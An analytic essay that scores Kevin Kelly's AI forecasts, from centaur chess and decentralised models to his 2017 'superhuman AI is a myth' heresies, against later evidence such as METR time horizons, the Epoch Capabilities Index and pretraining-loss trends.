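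The centaurs' advantage didn't last. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest chess programs, and programs have improved so much since that a human partner now adds little or nothing. Kelly also observed that chess programs had made people better at the game and keener to play it, which is still true.

A 2024 trial in JAMA Network Open provides a direct test of his wider claim in medicine. Fifty doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76 percent, and those with only the usual references scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. Written cases leave out the physical examination, and doctors might do better with practice. Kelly's claim that AI can help professionals do better work has partly held up, but his stronger claim, that a human-machine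 team will usually beat the machine, looks doubtful where the machine is already much better than the person.

His job forecasts in *The Inevitable* are harder to score. He expected automation to replace 70 percent of today's occupations before the end of the century, so that forecast is not yet due. His forecast that people's pay would depend on how well they work with robots is too vague to score. He also wrote that 90 percent of their co-workers would be unseen machines. In October 2026 Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI calculated that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. However, when Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own tasks that November, none met its standard for an employee, according to its summary in *Our latest work*.

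### From a few large AIs to billions of small ones

In 2014 Kelly thought AI's economics favoured a few giants, but by October 2026 he saw their dominance as temporary. He wrote in *Most Improbable Agent of You* that AI today is "probably the most centralized it will ever be". He expects that within a few years a model as capable as today's best will run on a device people own, and that within about a decade an individual will be able to afford to train one from scratch. He thinks the giant data centres will probably disappear.

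The forecast assumes that the cost of training a model will keep halving. If the cost is *C* today and halves every *h* months, it will be *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. Kelly put today's cost at half a billion dollars and the halving time at six to seven months. After ten years that gives a cost between about $500 and $3,500, which many people could afford. This requires at least 17 halvings in a row. If each halving took 13 months, the cost after ten years would still be about $830,000.

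The part of the forecast about people's own devices looks safer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the overall leaders on several tests. Those models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Larger open-weight models are closer still. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

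Open-weight models can still be too large for a personal computer, though. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Public tests may also make these models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that they were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

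Kelly's claim that the data centres will disappear is much less convincing. Brookings' *How AI’s future will echo the rise of the PC* also expects AI to move from central suppliers to personal machines, as computing once did, but much of that computing later moved back into data centres, even as home computers kept improving. Cheaper AI has so far led people to use much more of it. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Kelly himself treated the choice between centralised and decentralised AI as an open question in a scenario exercise described in Freethink's *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*. In November 2026, in *New Units of Knowledge*, he was still writing about "giant brains in the sky" that serve eight billion people.

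Kelly referred to Opus, so anyone could test his forecast about devices by using private tests to compare Anthropic's best Opus model of October 2026 with downloadable models that run on an ordinary laptop. If none matches it by about 2031, "a few years" will have been too optimistic. The training forecast can be checked around 2036. To test the claim about data centres, researchers would need to measure the share of all AI computing done on people's own devices. The market share of open-weight models wouldn't be enough, because companies run many of those in data centres too.

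*Swarm Intelligence*, which The Technium published on 12 October 2026, looks 50 years ahead. Kelly thinks a background of countless small AIs, in vehicles, buildings and tools, is more likely than one huge AI. He counts the frontier models of the day among them, so the survival of some very large systems wouldn't refute him. He claims more firmly that no single company or government will be able to control the whole. That forecast isn't due until 2076, but the share of the world's AI computing held by its largest owner would be an early sign of whether control is becoming concentrated.

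## The claim that superhuman AI is a myth

Kelly's preference for swarms of small AIs over one giant one goes back to *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, his 2017 essay on The Technium. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and answered each with what he called a heresy. The first four were that intelligence has many dimensions, that no mind is general-purpose, that human-like thought needs human-like material, and that intelligence has limits and AI is not growing exponentially. The fifth was the argument against thinkism.

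### Many kinds of thinking

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* draws intelligence as a single line that runs from small animals up to geniuses. Kelly thought this was as wrong as the old picture of evolution as a ladder, and he asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody can, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. So Kelly called "smarter than humans" meaningless and expected no single AI to beat people in every dimension.

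*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that Kelly's conclusion follows. It compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, so it makes sense to call any of those fielders the better player.

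In general, one mind is smarter than another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. That rule leaves the squirrel and the octopus unranked, as Kelly wanted, but an AI that beat people at everything would count as smarter than they are. A single score can mislead when neither mind is better across the board, because the ranking then depends on how the score weights different problems. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, defined intelligence as performance added up over all possible problems, with simple problems counting for more. Different weights could put either animal ahead, but a mind that did worse on every problem would score lower under any set of positive weights.

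Even if intelligence has many dimensions, an AI could be ahead of people on nearly all of them. Kelly's defenders can find a better argument in a comment under the Princeton post. Baseball coaches know what skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has a complete list of the skills that make up intelligence, so nobody could be sure that an AI had passed people on all of them. That uncertainty wouldn't make such an AI harder to build. The Princeton post's prediction that machines would pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, describes the years since 2017 well.

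### Tradeoffs and general models

Kelly's second argument comes from engineering. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, none of them very well, and he expected the same of minds: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions."

This is true when the specialist and the generalist have the same resources. Suppose a person has 10 units and puts 5 into each of two skills. A specialist AI with 10 units can put them all into one skill and beat any generalist of the same size at it. But a general AI with 20 units can put 10 into each skill and beat the person at both. It would still lose to a specialist with 20 units. Tradeoffs therefore hold AI to the human level only if its resources can't grow much beyond a person's.

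The blogger Kaura replied to Kelly and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had developed the same argument, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura argued that people have little total capacity to divide among mental skills. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brains also use a lot of energy, and neurons are already close to the size at which random misfiring would drown out their signals. Evolution also selected people for getting along in groups and having children, which requires thinking that an AI could do without. Kaura conceded that nothing can be optimal at everything, but argued that an AI only has to be better than people at the skills that change the world. Kaura also suggested that an AI could switch ways of thinking on and off to suit the task, so that many tradeoffs would be temporary.

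Many LLMs now do something like this. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Kelly could call that a society of specialists inside one machine, and he expected AIs to combine many modes of thinking.

General models have beaten some specialized models. In 2023 Google fine-tuned a language model for medicine, Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5 percent on questions like those in the American medical licensing exam. Later that year Microsoft researchers got GPT-4, a general model, to score 90.2 percent by changing only its prompts. In chess, specialized programs were still far ahead as of August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models that month, and Magnus Carlsen judged that it played at a rating of about 1,200, while the best chess programs are rated above 3,500. Kelly's maxim therefore failed as a general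 rule, though it describes some fields well.

If tradeoffs dominated, models that were good at one kind of task would tend to be worse at others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found the opposite in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). In a large set of language models, a single common factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores on standard tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who compared 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023, needed three factors to explain the variation: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Neither result shows that intelligence is one thing. Scores may rise together because larger models with more training data improve at everything, just as shoe size and reading ability rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. But the results do suggest that extra resources improve most skills at once, which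 a takeover by a general AI would require.

Two newer tests check whether general models can handle tasks they weren't prepared for. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. The gap shows how much the result still depends on the software around the model. Even so, going from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months is very fast progress for general models.

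The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model still fell short on most projects, so Kelly's forecast that no single AI will outdo people at everything has been right so far.

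Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Silicon, tissue and the limits of intelligence

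Computer scientists generally accept that any computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. People who expect silicon computers to run human minds rely on this principle. Kelly objected that real computers have limited time and memory, so two very different machines can't do the same thinking at the same speed. He argued that a very human-like mind would therefore need something like living brain tissue, and that having a baby would be cheaper than building such a mind.

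Both replies object that an AI doesn't have to think like a person to outperform one. Kelly partly agreed, since he considered AI's strangeness its greatest asset. His third point could therefore be entirely right without ruling out the takeover scenario. His forecast that cost would constrain copies of the human mind has held up, because nobody has made one. His stronger claim about tissue is too vague to score without an agreed measure of how human-like a thought process is.

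Kelly has since weakened his claim that human-like thought depends on what a mind is made of. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, published on The Technium, he says people's writing carries their reasoning in its structure, and a network trained on enough of it picks up "some patterns of human thinking". Since that network runs on silicon, if he is right, human-like thought depends at least partly on what a mind learns from, not only on what it is made of.

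In his fourth heresy, Kelly wrote that temperature, space and time are all finite, so reason probably is too, and he asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Some limits are certain. For example, a commenter on Kaura's essay pointed out that no method of sorting *N* items by comparing them can need fewer than about *N* log *N* comparisons. But a limit keeps AI from far surpassing people only if it is close to human ability. Kelly had already said that calculators and search engines exceed people in some dimensions, so the limit in those dimensions is clearly above human ability. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude did, which suggests that unaided people weren't at the limit in mathematics either.

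### Does AI double at regular intervals?

Kelly's test for exponential growth was whether AI doubled "in power on some regular interval", and he found "zero evidence" of that "no matter how you measure it". He wrote that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially.

That was mostly fair in 2017, when AI had no broad measure of ability. But it did have narrow ones, and the phrase "no matter how you measure it" includes those too. In ImageNet, a yearly contest for programs that label photographs, the winner's error rate fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016, halving about every two years. Kelly could reply that labelling photographs is only a small part of intelligence.

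METR introduced a broader measure in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they fit a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An exponential fits the growth of these horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does.

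GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. The February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours and 30 minutes. That is a 218-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. METR corrected an error in its method shortly afterwards, but even if the true figure for Opus were half as large, the horizon would have doubled about every five months. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon is shorter for both models, but it still grew about 100-fold, from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to 63 minutes for Opus.

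The pace has also picked up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 2026 data, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. Three years at that rate would be nine doublings, a 512-fold increase.

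On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score, AI gains a steady number of points a year rather than doubling. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the slope roughly doubled around then, when reasoning models arrived, but was nearly constant before and after.

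Both pictures can be right. In the model behind the index, an AI with ability *C* passes a test item of difficulty *D* with odds of *e*^(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where *a* is a constant for each test. Every extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, so when the score rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Ratios of scores are meaningless. GPT-4o scores 127 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, but that doesn't make the newer model 37 percent smarter. If the time horizon doubles three times a year while the index rises 14 points, each doubling corresponds to a little under 5 points.

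Kelly was right that exponential growth in intelligence means little without an agreed unit, but he made the broader claim that no measure showed such growth, and time horizons now do. His claim was partly right as a description of 2017, and he allowed that things could change, but it failed as a guide to the following decade. Kurzweil replied that exponential effort would add levels of ability at a steady pace, which describes the Epoch index fairly well.

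### From heresy to open question

In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (The Technium, 2025), Kelly proposed a research programme based on his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. He thinks intelligence is probably a compound of dozens or hundreds of simpler kinds of thinking, and that people mistake it for a single element, as chemists once did with water. He asked ChatGPT to draw up a table of these elements, and it suggested 49. Listing them doesn't show that they are separate, and Kelly suspected that many weren't. Finding out requires checking which abilities vary independently, as Burnell and colleagues tried to do.

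By early 2026 he had reduced the list to three broad modes in *Three Modes of Cognition*, on The Technium: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He considered LLMs very strong in the first, writing that their "book-smartness greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans" and that one model can supply "a whole country of PhD experts". This isn't a reversal, because he had said in 2017 that AIs would surpass people in some dimensions. But it is a very large concession, since reasoning from knowledge includes answering questions, doing research and most work on a computer.

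He went further in *Without a theory of intelligence*, which The Technium published on 17 August 2026. He now wrote that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many, a question he had answered flatly in his first heresy in 2017. He also wanted a theory that would show whether today's LLMs are 1 percent or 90 percent of the way to what a GPU could physically support, so he no longer had a view on how near the limit was. His practical forecasts hardly changed, though. In the same essay, he looked forward to thousands of different minds built for particular purposes.

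### Returns from larger networks

Kelly's doubts about LLMs are now mainly about scale. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?* he suspected "diminishing returns on scaling neural nets" and thought that adding neurons would stop helping at some point.

Returns have always diminished in one sense, because each further cut of about 11 percent in a language model's prediction error takes ten times as much computation. But Kelly's suspicion matters only if progress slows in practice, and in November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that progress had sped up.

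The evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that was held out of training. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

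The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) took this as confirmation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the method still works. But the acceleration may partly be catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. The sample of code was small. Kaplan (2026) showed in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

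Developers can also improve a model in ways other than pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. METR hypothesized on 5 December that this might explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the Epoch index didn't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

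Other measures also point to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got its boost from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did.

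Kelly's suspicion was only about network size, and none of these figures separates the effect of larger networks from that of better methods. He also gave no date, so the forecast is not yet due. But anyone who took it to mean that LLMs were about to level off in 2026 would have been wrong.

### Can an AI hold a job?

In *Three Modes of Cognition*, Kelly wrote that AIs "can't hold a real job in 2026" because they lack continuous learning and so never learn from their mistakes. A worker who starts out less able than an LLM improves every day, while the LLM doesn't retain corrections from one conversation to the next and improves at most once a year, when its maker retrains it.

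The details were already out of date. Chatbots can save notes about a user and reread them later, although this doesn't change the model's parameters. New versions also come out far more often than once a year. METR added four successive OpenAI models to its chart between November 2025 and April 2026.

His main point is stronger, and METR's description of its tests supports it. METR times skilled people who are new to each task, as a contractor or new hire would be. Someone who has worked on a project for a year would often be much faster, so a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an AI can do an experienced employee's day of work. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, and most jobs don't. Freelance projects similarly suit AI because the client explains what is wanted and the work ends on delivery. That helps explain how a model could match professionals on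 41 percent of such projects in the same month that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Kelly's claim about jobs has held up for 2026 if a real job means an open-ended position in which the worker is expected to improve, but not if paid projects count. His explanation, that AIs are unable to learn, is less certain, because poor judgement or unreliability could equally keep an AI out of a job. An employer could test this explanation by giving an agent the same job for six months and checking whether it still made the mistakes it made in its first week.
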